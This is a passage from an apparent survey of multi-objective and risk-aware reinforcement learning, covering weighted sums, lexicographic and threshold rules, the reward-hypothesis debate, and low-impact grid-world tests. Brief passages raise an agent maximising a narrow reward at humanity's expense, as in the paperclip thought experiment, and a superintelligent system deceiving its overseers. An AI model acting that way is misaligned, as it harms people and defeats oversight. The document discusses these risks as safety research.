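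The meaning of a weight depends on the units of its reward. If the owner measures breakage as a probability from 0 to 1 instead of a percentage, $\lambda$ has to be 100 times as large to produce the same behaviour. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* could use a weight of 0.25 for retrieval progress because both progress and the answer score run from 0 to 1. With that weight, an answer that scores 1 always outranks one that scores 0, whatever the agent retrieved. Progress can still reverse the order of answers with closer scores. An answer that scores 0.7 with no progress earns 0.70, while one that scores 0.5 with full progress earns 0.75. Before choosing the weight, the researchers applied several values to saved runs, including 3,840 in the main sample, and measured how often the order of two answers reversed. The progress bonus also gave the agent something to learn from in groups where all answers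 had the same score.

Designers of a risk objective often don't know the range of returns in advance, so they have to try weights and look at the results. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, did this for four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid figure walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time for 30,000 runs each, with five random seeds, on the reward

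$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{constraints}}$$

where $r_{\text{constraints}}$ is the number of safety constraints that the agent satisfies at that step. As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1, the agents soon began to respect the constraints, but too much weight on the constraints quickly damaged performance on the task.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe this reward as naive, and some of its weaknesses are visible in the formula. Adding another constraint makes safety count for more even if $\alpha$ stays the same. An agent also loses as much for a slight violation as for a severe one. The researchers recommend reporting the return on each objective separately, so that people can see how a policy trades one objective against another. That seems a minimum requirement for any weighted sum that includes risk, since one policy can be much more dangerous than another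 with the same total.

Vamplew and colleagues report a similar difficulty in their work on side effects, where on some problems a single-reward agent was much harder and slower to tune to a safe policy than a multi-objective one. They explain that returns can respond to the weights in a highly non-linear way, as the robot's do around $\lambda = 1$. Even a well-tuned weight does not guarantee safety. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that when safety is just another objective, whether the agent meets a safety requirement depends on the preference its designers chose.

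### Minimising the largest shortfall

*Tchebycheff scalarisation* can reach policies in a dent. It starts from the best value $V_i^*$ that any policy achieves on each objective, and measures how far a policy falls short of it. The agent then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ w_i\,\big(V_i^* - V_i^\pi\big)$$

For the delivery robot, the best values are 20 points and 0% breakage. The short route misses these by 0 points and 10 percentage points, the middle route by 6 and 5, and the long route by 10 and 0. With both weights at 1, the routes' largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10 respectively, so the middle route wins. If the owner keeps the task weight at 1 and varies the breakage weight $w$, the short route wins below 0.6, the middle route between 0.6 and 2, and the long route above 2.

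Letting the robot randomise also gives the owner finer control over the risk. Taking the short route with probability $p$ leaves a shortfall of $10 - 10p$ points on the task and $10p$ percentage points on breakage. The larger of the two weighted shortfalls is smallest when they are equal, at $p = 1/(1+w)$, so the risk of breakage is $10/(1+w)$ per cent. A breakage weight of 1 gives a 5% risk, 1.5 gives 4% and 4 gives 2%. Under a weighted sum, the owner could only switch between 10% and 0%.

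The maximum has a sharp corner where one shortfall overtakes another, which is awkward for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. It can also leave ties, because a policy may improve on one objective without changing the largest shortfall. Li and colleagues use a smooth version:

$$\mu \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(V_i^* + \iota - V_i^\pi)}{\mu}\right)$$

Here $\iota$ is a small constant and $\mu$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\mu$ approaches 0, the result approaches the largest weighted shortfall. Li and colleagues prove that varying the weights makes it possible to reach every policy that is Pareto-optimal among the safe ones, and that for given positive weights all the best policies have the same values. They use the formula only to balance the task objectives, and separate limits determine which policies are safe.

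Their proof depends on the agent being free to choose actions at random, and the robot example shows why. With both weights at 1, $\mu = 1$ and $\iota = 0$, the middle route scores 6.3 and the other two score 10, where lower is better. At $\mu = 100$, the smooth formula behaves almost like a weighted sum, and the middle route scores 74.8, slightly worse than the other two at 74.4. Tchebycheff scalarisation also requires the best value on each objective, which is usually unknown. Li and colleagues have to estimate it by solving a separate problem for every objective. Because a maximum doesn't add up step by step, the designers can no longer give the agent a single reward and use an ordinary algorithm.

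### Silver and Vamplew on whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a *scalar*, a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as cautious or adventurous attitudes to risk. In their view, multi-objective learning is suited to special cases, and a method that solves the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward will also solve those cases. Their co-author Richard Sutton had earlier put forward the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall him saying, after a talk they gave in 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective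 problem".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted sums miss some policies and that no scalar can express a strict order of priority between objectives. They argue that vector methods, not scalar ones, are more general, because a vector method can treat a single reward as a vector with one component, while a scalar method can't handle several objectives until somebody has combined them. They add that keeping objectives separate lets an agent adapt quickly when priorities change.

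Vamplew and colleagues also cite biology as evidence against a single reward. Animals pursue food, water, safety and company, and the brain values food more when the animal is hungry. This seems one of their weaker arguments, since a scalar reward can depend on the state, which can include hunger. They concede that evolution selects only for reproductive success, and that an agent with one reward might likewise develop several internal ones. They answer that designers who can specify several rewards directly have no reason to wait for this to happen.

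Designers could also give a single-reward agent a non-linear combination of the objectives as its reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that should do as well as possible on one objective provided that it reaches a threshold on another. The agent may reach the threshold and then fall below it again, so a program outside the agent has to keep the running totals and give the reward only at the end. The agent learns slowly from such rare rewards. Where events are uncertain, it also needs the running totals as part of its state. It can optimise only ESR, because the program scores each run before any averaging. These are serious drawbacks, but they mostly concern how well the agent learns, while Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about what a scalar reward can achieve in principle.

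The two groups disagree most sharply about safety. To illustrate how many abilities a simple reward can produce, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all resources. They would give the agent further objectives, such as safety and respect for the law.

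The comparison shows the danger of a reward that leaves out harm, but not that the reward has to be a vector. Designers could subtract a penalty for harm from the pebble count and still have a scalar. A reader of the post made a related objection, asking what multi-objective learning offered beyond the obvious consequences of splitting the reward into several channels.

The stronger part of the safety case is about who sets the trade-off and whether they can correct it. Like Hayes and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues don't want engineers to make this choice for everyone else. They would have an overseer pick from a set of policies, review the outcome and pick again. They also want the agent to recognise trade-offs it hasn't encountered before. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, a system that has never had to weigh an animal's life against lost production could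 shut down or ask a person. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, and that multi-objective methods generally take more computation. Their arguments don't prove that a scalar reward is insufficient for intelligent behaviour, but they give designers a practical reason to keep the risk signal separate, even if they later add it to the task reward.

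### Can one number rank the outcomes?

The dispute is about whether a single number for each run can express what people want, and whether that number can be a sum of rewards that each depend only on the current step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what one means by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are full records of what an agent observes and does. Since events may be uncertain, the preferences also cover lotteries over histories.

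The question of a single number has a classical answer from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a number for each history, averaged over what might happen, can represent the preferences exactly when four conditions hold:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
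- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B still does after mixing each with the same chance of C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A safety limit can break independence. Suppose the robot's owner wants the highest task return with an average breakage rate of at most 5%. The owner prefers the middle route to the short one, which exceeds the limit. But if the robot takes the long route on half of all days, taking the middle route on the rest averages 12 points at a 2.5% risk, while taking the short route averages 15 points at 5%. Both mixes are within the limit, so the owner now prefers the short route. No way of scoring individual deliveries can produce both preferences. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a small abstract problem.

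Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity. An owner who minimises breakage first, and considers points only to settle ties, will prefer a slow but perfectly safe route to any mixture that includes the short route, however small the chance of taking it, so no probability makes the owner indifferent between the two.

Completeness is also open to doubt because, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, some people consider values such as happiness and justice incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A reward function cannot express this. They conclude that researchers should know what they give up by using scalar rewards, not that they should abandon them. For a risk objective, the loss may be considerable if its designers think that no amount of output compensates for a death.

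### Can the number be a sum of steps?

Even when the four conditions hold, the utility $u$ may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that one can always divide it into rewards by giving the agent the change in utility after each step, $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $t$ the new step. The agent can therefore receive a non-linear reward before the end of the run. But unlike an ordinary reward, which depends only on the step itself, this reward also depends on everything that came before it.

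For an ordinary reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. If the same step $t$ comes before two possible futures, it must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, and change nothing else. Utility then takes the familiar form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

where $h$ is now the history that follows $t$. An agent whose utility is the smaller of two totals fails this test. If it starts from nothing, rewards of (4, 4) are better than (0, 5), by a utility of 4 to 0. If it has just collected (5, 0), they are worse, by 4 to 5. The earlier step has turned a preference of 4 into one of −1, so $\gamma(t)$ would have to be −¼. One number per run still describes what this agent wants, but a sum of ordinary rewards doesn't.

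Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank all policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They prove that if some per-step reward gives the same ranking as such a rule in the same environment, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from trivial cases, this means that no per-step reward can reproduce the ranking given by a rule that puts one objective strictly first, maximises the lowest return, counts how many objectives reach a threshold, or maximises one return while keeping another above a limit. They compare their theorem to a result by John Harsanyi (1955), who showed that under certain assumptions about fairness and uncertainty, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

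Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a curved utility function, under which each extra point is worth less than the one before. The utility functions of loss-averse agents are curved in this way too. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no per-step reward can reproduce such a curve over all conceivable runs, because any reward that ranks the runs in the same order can only stretch and shift the original returns. This counts against Silver and colleagues' claim that a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk, at least if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

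These theorems are less damaging to scalar rewards than they may appear, because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy the best, some reward would work for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The robot's owner could reward it for entering the middle corridor, but the owner would already have to know the right route, and the same reward may be useless in another building. Skalse and Abate also argue that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones they do find.

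The same problem affects instructions about what an agent should remain *able* to do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. Skalse and Abate can construct an ordinary reward that matches such an instruction in any one environment, but unless the instruction is trivial, no single reward matches it in every environment. Side-effect measures such as relative reachability have this form, so they need a model or an estimate of what the agent can still reach.

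Adding memory to the state solves some of these problems. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designers care enough about a steady total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which requires remembering the first reward. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends such an enlarged state for algorithms that learn Q-values under a non-linear utility function. The enlarged state also works for the agent that maximises the smaller of two totals. It can't produce the owner's ranking under a 5% limit on average breakage, because that ranking depends on how often the robot takes each route, which a record of one delivery doesn't show.

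## Ranking objectives and setting safety thresholds

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on the task make up for any amount of harm. Designers who want to prevent this can rank the objectives instead, so that the agent considers the second only after dealing with the first.

### Three rules for comparing outcomes

Suppose the risk objective comes first and the primary objective second, so that each policy has a value vector $(v_1, v_2)$ with risk in first place. *Strict lexicographic ordering* works like the order of words in a dictionary. It ranks $\mathbf{u}$ above $\mathbf{v}$ if

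$$u_1 > v_1 \quad\text{or}\quad (u_1 = v_1 \text{ and } u_2 > v_2)$$

The delivery robot therefore takes the long route, which never ends in a breakage. Points would matter only if another route had exactly the same breakage rate. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) argues that this order is too rigid because it rejects a large saving even when the risk is minimal.

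*Slack* is a loss $\delta$ that the designers will accept on the first objective. If $v_1^*$ is the best value that any policy achieves, every policy with $v_1 \ge v_1^* - \delta$ is acceptable, and the agent picks the acceptable policy with the highest $v_2$. With a slack of 5 percentage points, the middle and long routes are both acceptable, and the robot takes the middle one because it has the higher $v_2$.

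Slack has to be measured from the best policy rather than between pairs of policies. Suppose the robot ignored any difference in risk of up to 5 points between two routes. It would prefer the short route to the middle one, and the middle route to the long one, because it would ignore the difference in risk and choose the faster route. But it would prefer the long route to the short one, because the long route's risk is 10 points lower. Its preferences would then form a cycle, with no best route.

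*Thresholded lexicographic ordering* (TLO) uses a fixed level $\tau$ and treats all values above it as equal. It ranks $\mathbf{u}$ above $\mathbf{v}$ if

$$\min(u_1,\tau) > \min(v_1,\tau) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\min(u_1,\tau) = \min(v_1,\tau) \text{ and } u_2 > v_2\big)$$

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a journey to explain the difference between slack and a threshold. With slack, a traveller wants the journey to take at most 20% longer than the fastest route, while with a threshold, the traveller wants to arrive within 30 minutes. The robot's choices show what happens if someone closes the long route.

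| Rule | All routes open | Long route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, safety first | Long (0%) | Middle (5%) |
| Slack of 5 percentage points | Middle (5%) | Short (10%) |
| Threshold at 5% risk | Middle (5%) | Middle (5%) |
| Threshold at 2% risk | Long (0%) | Middle (5%) |

Once the long route closes, the lowest possible risk is 5%, so the slack rule accepts 10%. A threshold doesn't rise with the lowest possible risk, but designers may set it at a level that no policy can reach, as in the last row. TLO then chooses the safest route available, whereas a problem with a hard limit on risk would have no solution.

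### Putting the task first

Designers also have to decide which objective comes first. If every route carries some risk and the robot may stay in the depot, a strict safety-first rule keeps it there. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead put the task first, and their agent reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a set amount of task reward, called the slack. With a slack of 8 points, the robot may take any route worth at least 12, so it takes the middle route and accepts a 5% risk. If every route worth 12 points or more were very dangerous, it would still take the least dangerous of them, so this order suits only the non-catastrophic harm for which they designed the method.

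Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. Their algorithm first solves the task as usual, then disables every action that causes a side effect and solves it again. The slack is the difference between the values of the two solutions. For the robot, this is 20 − 10 = 10 points. If the task cannot be solved without the disabled actions, the algorithm returns infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.

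The agent may sacrifice too much task value for a small reduction in side effects. In one example, an agent avoids all side effects with a slack of 50% of its best task value. A slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of only 3 units, which many users might prefer, but the algorithm doesn't search for such compromises.

### Spreading the slack over a run

An agent chooses one action at a time, so it needs a rule for how much it may give up at each step. Wray and colleagues assume a known model of the environment. Their algorithm solves for the first objective, discards every action whose Q-value is more than $\eta$ below the best one in that state, and solves for the next objective with the remaining actions. In the worst case the agent gives up $\eta$ at every step, so its total loss is

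$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

Setting $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ keeps this loss within $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a slack of $\delta = 10$ seconds, the agent may give up only a tenth of a second per step. Tercan and Prabhu observe that slacks with this guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want.

The order of the objectives can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues planned routes for a semi-autonomous car using road data from ten American cities. When the driver was alert, travel time came first, with a slack of 10 seconds that let the planner favour roads where the car could drive itself. When the driver was tired, reducing fatigue came first. On a map of Boston, the resulting plan sent alert drivers by a more direct route and tired drivers by a longer one where the car could drive itself. On the largest map, New York,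 the algorithm took 16,219 seconds on an ordinary processor and 526 on a graphics card, while a weighted sum took 14,522 on the ordinary processor. Wray and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when different states have different orders, but only under an assumption about which group of states converges first.

### Learning a strict order from experience

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), drop the need for a model. Their value-based method keeps a separate table of Q-values for each objective and repeats four steps:

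1. With a small probability, which shrinks over time, take a random action.
2. Otherwise, find the highest Q-value for the first objective and keep every action within a tolerance $\tau$ of it. (This $\tau$ is a small margin, not the threshold in TLO.)
3. Among those actions, do the same for the second objective, and so on down the list, then pick at random from what is left.
4. After seeing the rewards and the next state $s'$, update every table:

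$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in A_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $A_i(s')$ contains the actions that pass the filters for all higher-ranked objectives. This restriction keeps the values in the task table from being based on later actions that the risk table rules out. The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without it the second objective would hardly ever affect the choice.

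Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite problem, provided that the agent keeps trying every action and $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. Designers usually can't know that gap in advance. For any other value of $\tau$, the eventual loss on each of the top two objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. This bound can be weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the permitted loss is 1, which allows certain failure if the first objective is to minimise the probability of failure.

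Their second method adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly. Let $K_1(\theta)$ and $K_2(\theta)$ measure its performance on the two objectives. The algorithm first improves $K_1$ until it settles at a level $k_1$, and then looks for

$$\max_\theta K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau$$

The lexicographic algorithm enforces the safety condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on safety that rises whenever $K_1$ falls too low. It trains on both objectives at once, with a faster learning rate for the first. Each update is a weighted sum of the two gradients, and the weights change during training. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the underlying algorithm reaches a local or global optimum with one reward, the lexicographic version does the same for the ordered list of objectives. If the optimum is only local, the agent may settle on a policy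 that is less safe than a very different one would be.

They tested both methods on randomly generated problems with up to 16 rewards, and the learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. They then compared them with three constrained algorithms on tasks with a reward and a safety cost, running each algorithm ten times:

- In a pole-balancing task with a cart that had to stay in a safe region, the value-based agent earned the most reward of the agents that learned fairly safe policies. The two policy-based agents cut the cost further and earned less.
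- In a large grid where one move in ten went in a random direction, the value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-based agents were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms and earned more than any of them.
- At a busy road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, though all still learned to reach their destination more often.

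Skalse and colleagues say that the lexicographic agents fail gracefully at the junction, since they improve the second objective when the first is too hard. This is worrying when the first objective is to limit risk. A car that crashes as often as a random driver should probably not set off, but a ranking alone does not set a level of risk at which the agent has to stop. Any assurance of safety also applies only to the policy at the end of training, not to the agent's behaviour during it.

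### Why thresholds need memory

With a threshold, as with the smaller of two totals, the best action depends on the rewards so far, a problem that a strict order does not cause. Suppose the delivery robot may do at most 5 points of damage per run. In one corridor it can go round some mugs or squeeze past them, which saves time but does 3 points of damage. If it has done 1 point of damage so far, it should squeeze past and finish with 4. If it has already done 4, it should go round, because squeezing past would bring the total to 7. Ordinary Q-learning stores one value per state and action, and this value covers only future rewards. The robot therefore compares only the 3 points ahead with the limit of 5, and squeezes past every time.

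The remedy is again to include the running total in the state. Tercan and Prabhu work this out for a driver who crosses the country with a toll budget of $B$ dollars. The employer pays all tolls within the budget, so the driver has no reason to save, and wants only to end up somewhere pleasant. The enlarged state is $(s, c)$, where $s$ is the current city and $c$ is the money left. Every toll reduces $c$, and the driver receives a single reward:

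$$\hat R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the trip goes on} \\ p(s') & \text{if it ends in city } s' \text{ with } c' \ge 0 \\ \lambda c' & \text{if it ends over budget} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(s')$ is the pleasure of arriving in $s'$ and is always positive, $c'$ is the money left at the end, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. Any trip within budget scores above zero and any other trip scores below it, so this reward ranks trips as TLO would. Ordinary algorithms with convergence proofs can then solve the problem.

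The enlarged state slows learning, because the agent has to learn what to do in each city for every possible balance. The agent may also learn to avoid finishing, because until it has learned to stay within budget, every final city brings a negative reward, while driving on carries no penalty. With several thresholds, designers also have to find out which ones the agent can meet together. They could add them one at a time, but they may be unable to tell an impossible combination from one that the agent is learning slowly. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when later rewards are discounted, the best action for the same state and running total may depend on the time, because future rewards count for less later on. They therefore add the current discount $\gamma^t$ to the state.

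Thresholds can also fail when the first objective gives a reward only at the end. Tercan and Prabhu built a small maze in which reaching the goal comes first and avoiding bad tiles second. With discounting, only the last move before the goal has the full value, so no earlier move meets the threshold and the agent ignores the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal within reach has the full value, so the agent can meet the threshold without ever going there. Slack produces the intended path only if the discount factor is below 0.62, but designers usually set it close to 1.

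Their main proposal computes the direction in which to change the policy's parameters for each objective, without using Q-values. It follows the direction for the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If that direction would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm turns it towards the direction that improves the higher-ranked one. If it turns only far enough to avoid immediate harm, a step of any real length can still worsen the higher-ranked objective because the surface is curved. Designers therefore set an extra safety angle.

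In a maze where avoiding bad tiles came first, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes, compared with 4 of 10 in a maze where reaching the goal came first. Thresholded Q-learning fails in these settings, so the method is an improvement, but a designer who trains one agent would still have a substantial chance of getting a bad one. In a third test, which had six objectives, the result depended heavily on the angle.

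### When averages hide the outcome

Even when the state includes the running total, an agent can misjudge an action because its Q-values are averages. Suppose utility is the smaller of two returns, $\min(v_1, v_2)$, and what matters is the utility of each run. In some state, one action leads to (10, 0) and another to (0, 10). Both have a utility of 0, so the agent chooses between them at random. The Q-value of the action that leads to this state then averages to (5, 5), so the agent expects a utility of 5 but always gets 0. It will therefore choose that action over one that guarantees (4, 4).

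Vamplew and colleagues use the term *value function interference* for the errors that can arise when an agent averages the values of actions that it ranks equally but that differ on individual objectives. This can't happen with a single reward, because equally good actions then have the same value, and so does their average. With a weighted sum of objectives, the averaging doesn't change which action is best. Random events can also cause interference. If an action does no damage half the time and 10 points of damage otherwise, its average damage of 5 meets a limit of 5, but half of the runs exceed the limit.

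In the experiments, utility is twice the first return minus the product of the other two. One choice gives returns of either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), each with a utility of 9, but the average of these returns, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of 5. The other choice always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7, so an agent that relies on average returns picks it even though it is worse. When the environment determined the outcome at random, all but one of the trials with a learning rate of 0.7 or less ended with the wrong choice. Each setting had 100 trials of 500 episodes.

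When the agent's own choice between tied actions determined the outcome, a fixed rule for breaking ties led to the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. Many other trials still failed, apparently because the agent's estimate of which action was better kept changing during learning. When Vamplew and colleagues made one of the tied actions worse by 0.0001, almost all trials succeeded. Real tasks may rarely have exact ties, but neural networks also switch often between actions of similar value, so the problem may be worse with them than with the small tables used here.

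An agent could instead learn the whole distribution of return vectors and apply the utility function to each possible outcome. It could also learn a single value from the change in utility at each step, but it would lose the separate estimates that help people understand its choices.

### Errors near the threshold

Q-learning tends to overestimate values when it uses an approximation such as a neural network, because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) may not, because a policy just below the threshold can appear to be above it.

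Vamplew and colleagues measured this on a task in which a submarine trades treasure against time. They added artificial errors to the true returns of the task's ten Pareto-optimal policies, then applied each rule 1,000 times with varying weights or thresholds. When every policy had the same error, the weighted sum always chose correctly. TLO made many wrong choices even when the errors were very small, and almost all its choices were wrong when they were large. Tchebycheff scalarisation fell between the two. In one TLO case, the time threshold was −13 and a policy had a true return of 18.5 for treasure and −14 for time. An error of 2.5 moved that policy from eighth place to first. When the errors differed between policies, all three rules made wrong choices, and TLO still made far more than the weighted sum.

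This experiment left out learning, so it shows how sensitive each rule is but not how often real agents go wrong. Overestimates are still troubling for a risk objective because harm counts as a negative reward, so an overestimate makes an action look safer than it is. Designers could compensate by setting the threshold stricter than they need, but they would have to know roughly how large the errors are.

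### Building the order into the environment

The robot's owner could get strict safety-first behaviour from a weighted sum by setting a large enough penalty for each breakage. With any penalty above 1 point per percentage point of risk, the robot takes the long route. Manel Rodriguez-Soto and others developed this idea into a design method in 2021, originally for ethical objectives. Designers start with an environment that has two rewards and a strict order between them, and look for a weight large enough that following the order always gives the highest weighted sum. They then give the agent only that sum as its reward.

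This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof about strict orders, since the weight only has to rank the right policy first. The original method guarantees a suitable weight because it uses learning algorithms that are sure to converge. However, it has to find the best policies for a range of weights, which means solving a separate learning problem for each. A later version for larger problems replaced the exact algorithms with neural networks and searched for the weight by trial and error. That search took 85.71% of the total computation in the original experiments.

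Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues propose a shortcut in *Safety embedding* (2025). They train one agent with Skalse and colleagues' policy-based method, ranking safety first, and record how the weights on the two objectives change. They then use the final weights to combine the two rewards into a single reward for new agents. They test this on a simulated car that controls its own steering and throttle. The car loses 2,000 points if it crashes or leaves the road. The safety reward also includes a penalty for driving too slowly, because a car that put safety first would otherwise have an incentive to stay parked. With the penalty, a car parked perfectly in the right-hand lane loses 0.075 points per step, while one moving at 20 km/h or more in the same position gains 0.625.

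Mayoral-Macau and colleagues describe this as work in progress and report that it is effective in the simulator, from which they had removed all randomness. They don't prove that the final weights are large enough. They hope that weights from one road will also work on others, but this is not guaranteed. For example, a penalty of 2 points per percentage point of risk was ample in the delivery robot's old building, but if the robot moves to a building where a shortcut saves 30 points at a 1% risk of breakage, it will take the shortcut.

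## Grid-world tests of low-impact and loss-averse agents

Researchers have compared thresholds, weighted sums and curved utility functions on four grid-world tasks built for *low-impact* agents, whose risk objective is to change as little as possible beyond what the task requires. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues, 2021) tests several ways of combining an impact signal with the task reward. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compares curved utility functions with a threshold on the same tasks.

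### Four tasks and a hidden score

The agent receives a primary reward and an impact signal. The researchers judge it by a score it never sees, which is the primary return minus a penalty for harm that remains at the end of the run. Leike and colleagues suggested using hidden scores in 2017 to study badly specified rewards.

| Task | Primary reward | Impact level | Hidden penalty at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
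| Breakable bottles | +25 per bottle delivered, −1 per step | −1 while a bottle is on the ground | 50 per bottle on the ground |
| Unbreakable bottles | Same | Same, but the agent can pick the bottle up | Same |
| Sokoban | +50 at the goal, −1 per step | −1 while the box is out of place | 25 per wall that the box touches |
| Doors | +50 at the goal, −1 per step | −1 while any door is open | 10 per open door |

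In the bottle tasks, the agent moves along a row of five squares, with a supply of bottles at one end and a delivery point at the other. It has to deliver two bottles and can carry both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one at each of the three squares in between. If it carries them one at a time, it never drops any and scores 36. Carrying both saves a return trip of eight moves, so it scores 44 if nothing falls.

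The chance of a drop is $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. If a bottle breaks, the agent needs nine more steps to fetch another, so carrying both earns an average primary return of $0.729 \times 44 + 0.271 \times 35 \approx 41.6$. This is higher than 36, so an agent given only the primary reward will carry both. Its average hidden score is then $41.6 - 0.271 \times 50 \approx 28.0$, well below 36. With unbreakable bottles, the agent should carry both and pick up any it drops.

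In the Doors task, the agent can take a corridor around the doors in 10 moves or go straight through them in 6. The researchers want it to go through and close the doors behind it, which takes 8 moves. The reported scores imply that there are two doors and that the last move carries no penalty. Leaving both doors open earns a primary score of 45 but a hidden score of 25, while closing them earns 43 on both scores.

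Sokoban, named after a puzzle game about pushing boxes, has a box in the agent's way. Pushing it down is quicker but leaves it stuck in a corner, where it touches two walls. Pushing it left takes more steps, but the agent can undo the push. The best hidden score is 40, and an agent that pushes the box into the corner gets −4.

### An impact signal that cancels out

Vamplew and colleagues compute the impact signal from a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that depends only on the state. In these tasks it is the impact level in the table. The agent receives the change in potential at each step:

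$$r^A_{t+1} = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends are left:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r^A_{t+1} = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The four tasks have no discounting and start with a potential of 0, so the total is the potential of the final state. An agent receives −1 for opening a door and +1 for closing it, which adds up to 0 however many times it does both. If the designers had rewarded closing doors without penalising opening them, the agent could have kept earning points forever by opening and closing the same door.

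The potential penalises the agent once for a broken bottle, no matter when it breaks. If the agent instead lost 1 point for every step on which a bottle lies broken, a bottle broken early would lower the score more than one broken just before the end, although the damage is the same.

Vamplew and colleagues add that, with this signal, the agent can work out the harm so far, $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0)$, from the current state, so it doesn't need the running total that a threshold usually requires. Smith and colleagues tried adding past returns to the state in these four tasks, found no improvement and left the returns out.

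The agent receives no net penalty for harm that it later reverses, because the changes in potential cancel. If a dog escapes while the door is open, closing the door brings the signal back to 0 unless the potential also includes the dog. The potential in these tasks also measures departure from the starting arrangement, which is a poor baseline when other people or events change the world. Only the agent changes anything in the four tasks, so they cannot test for this problem.

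### Paralysis and noisy estimates

Vamplew and colleagues compared an ordinary Q-learning agent with agents that choose actions by various rules based on lexicographic ordering. One version of TLO sets a threshold only on the impact objective. Smith and colleagues call this version TLO<sup>A</sup>, where A stands for alignment, and chose it as the baseline to improve on. A *complete* version sets a threshold for every objective, so the agent tries to reach an acceptable level on all of them before improving any of them further. Below, "TLO" refers to TLO<sup>A</sup>.

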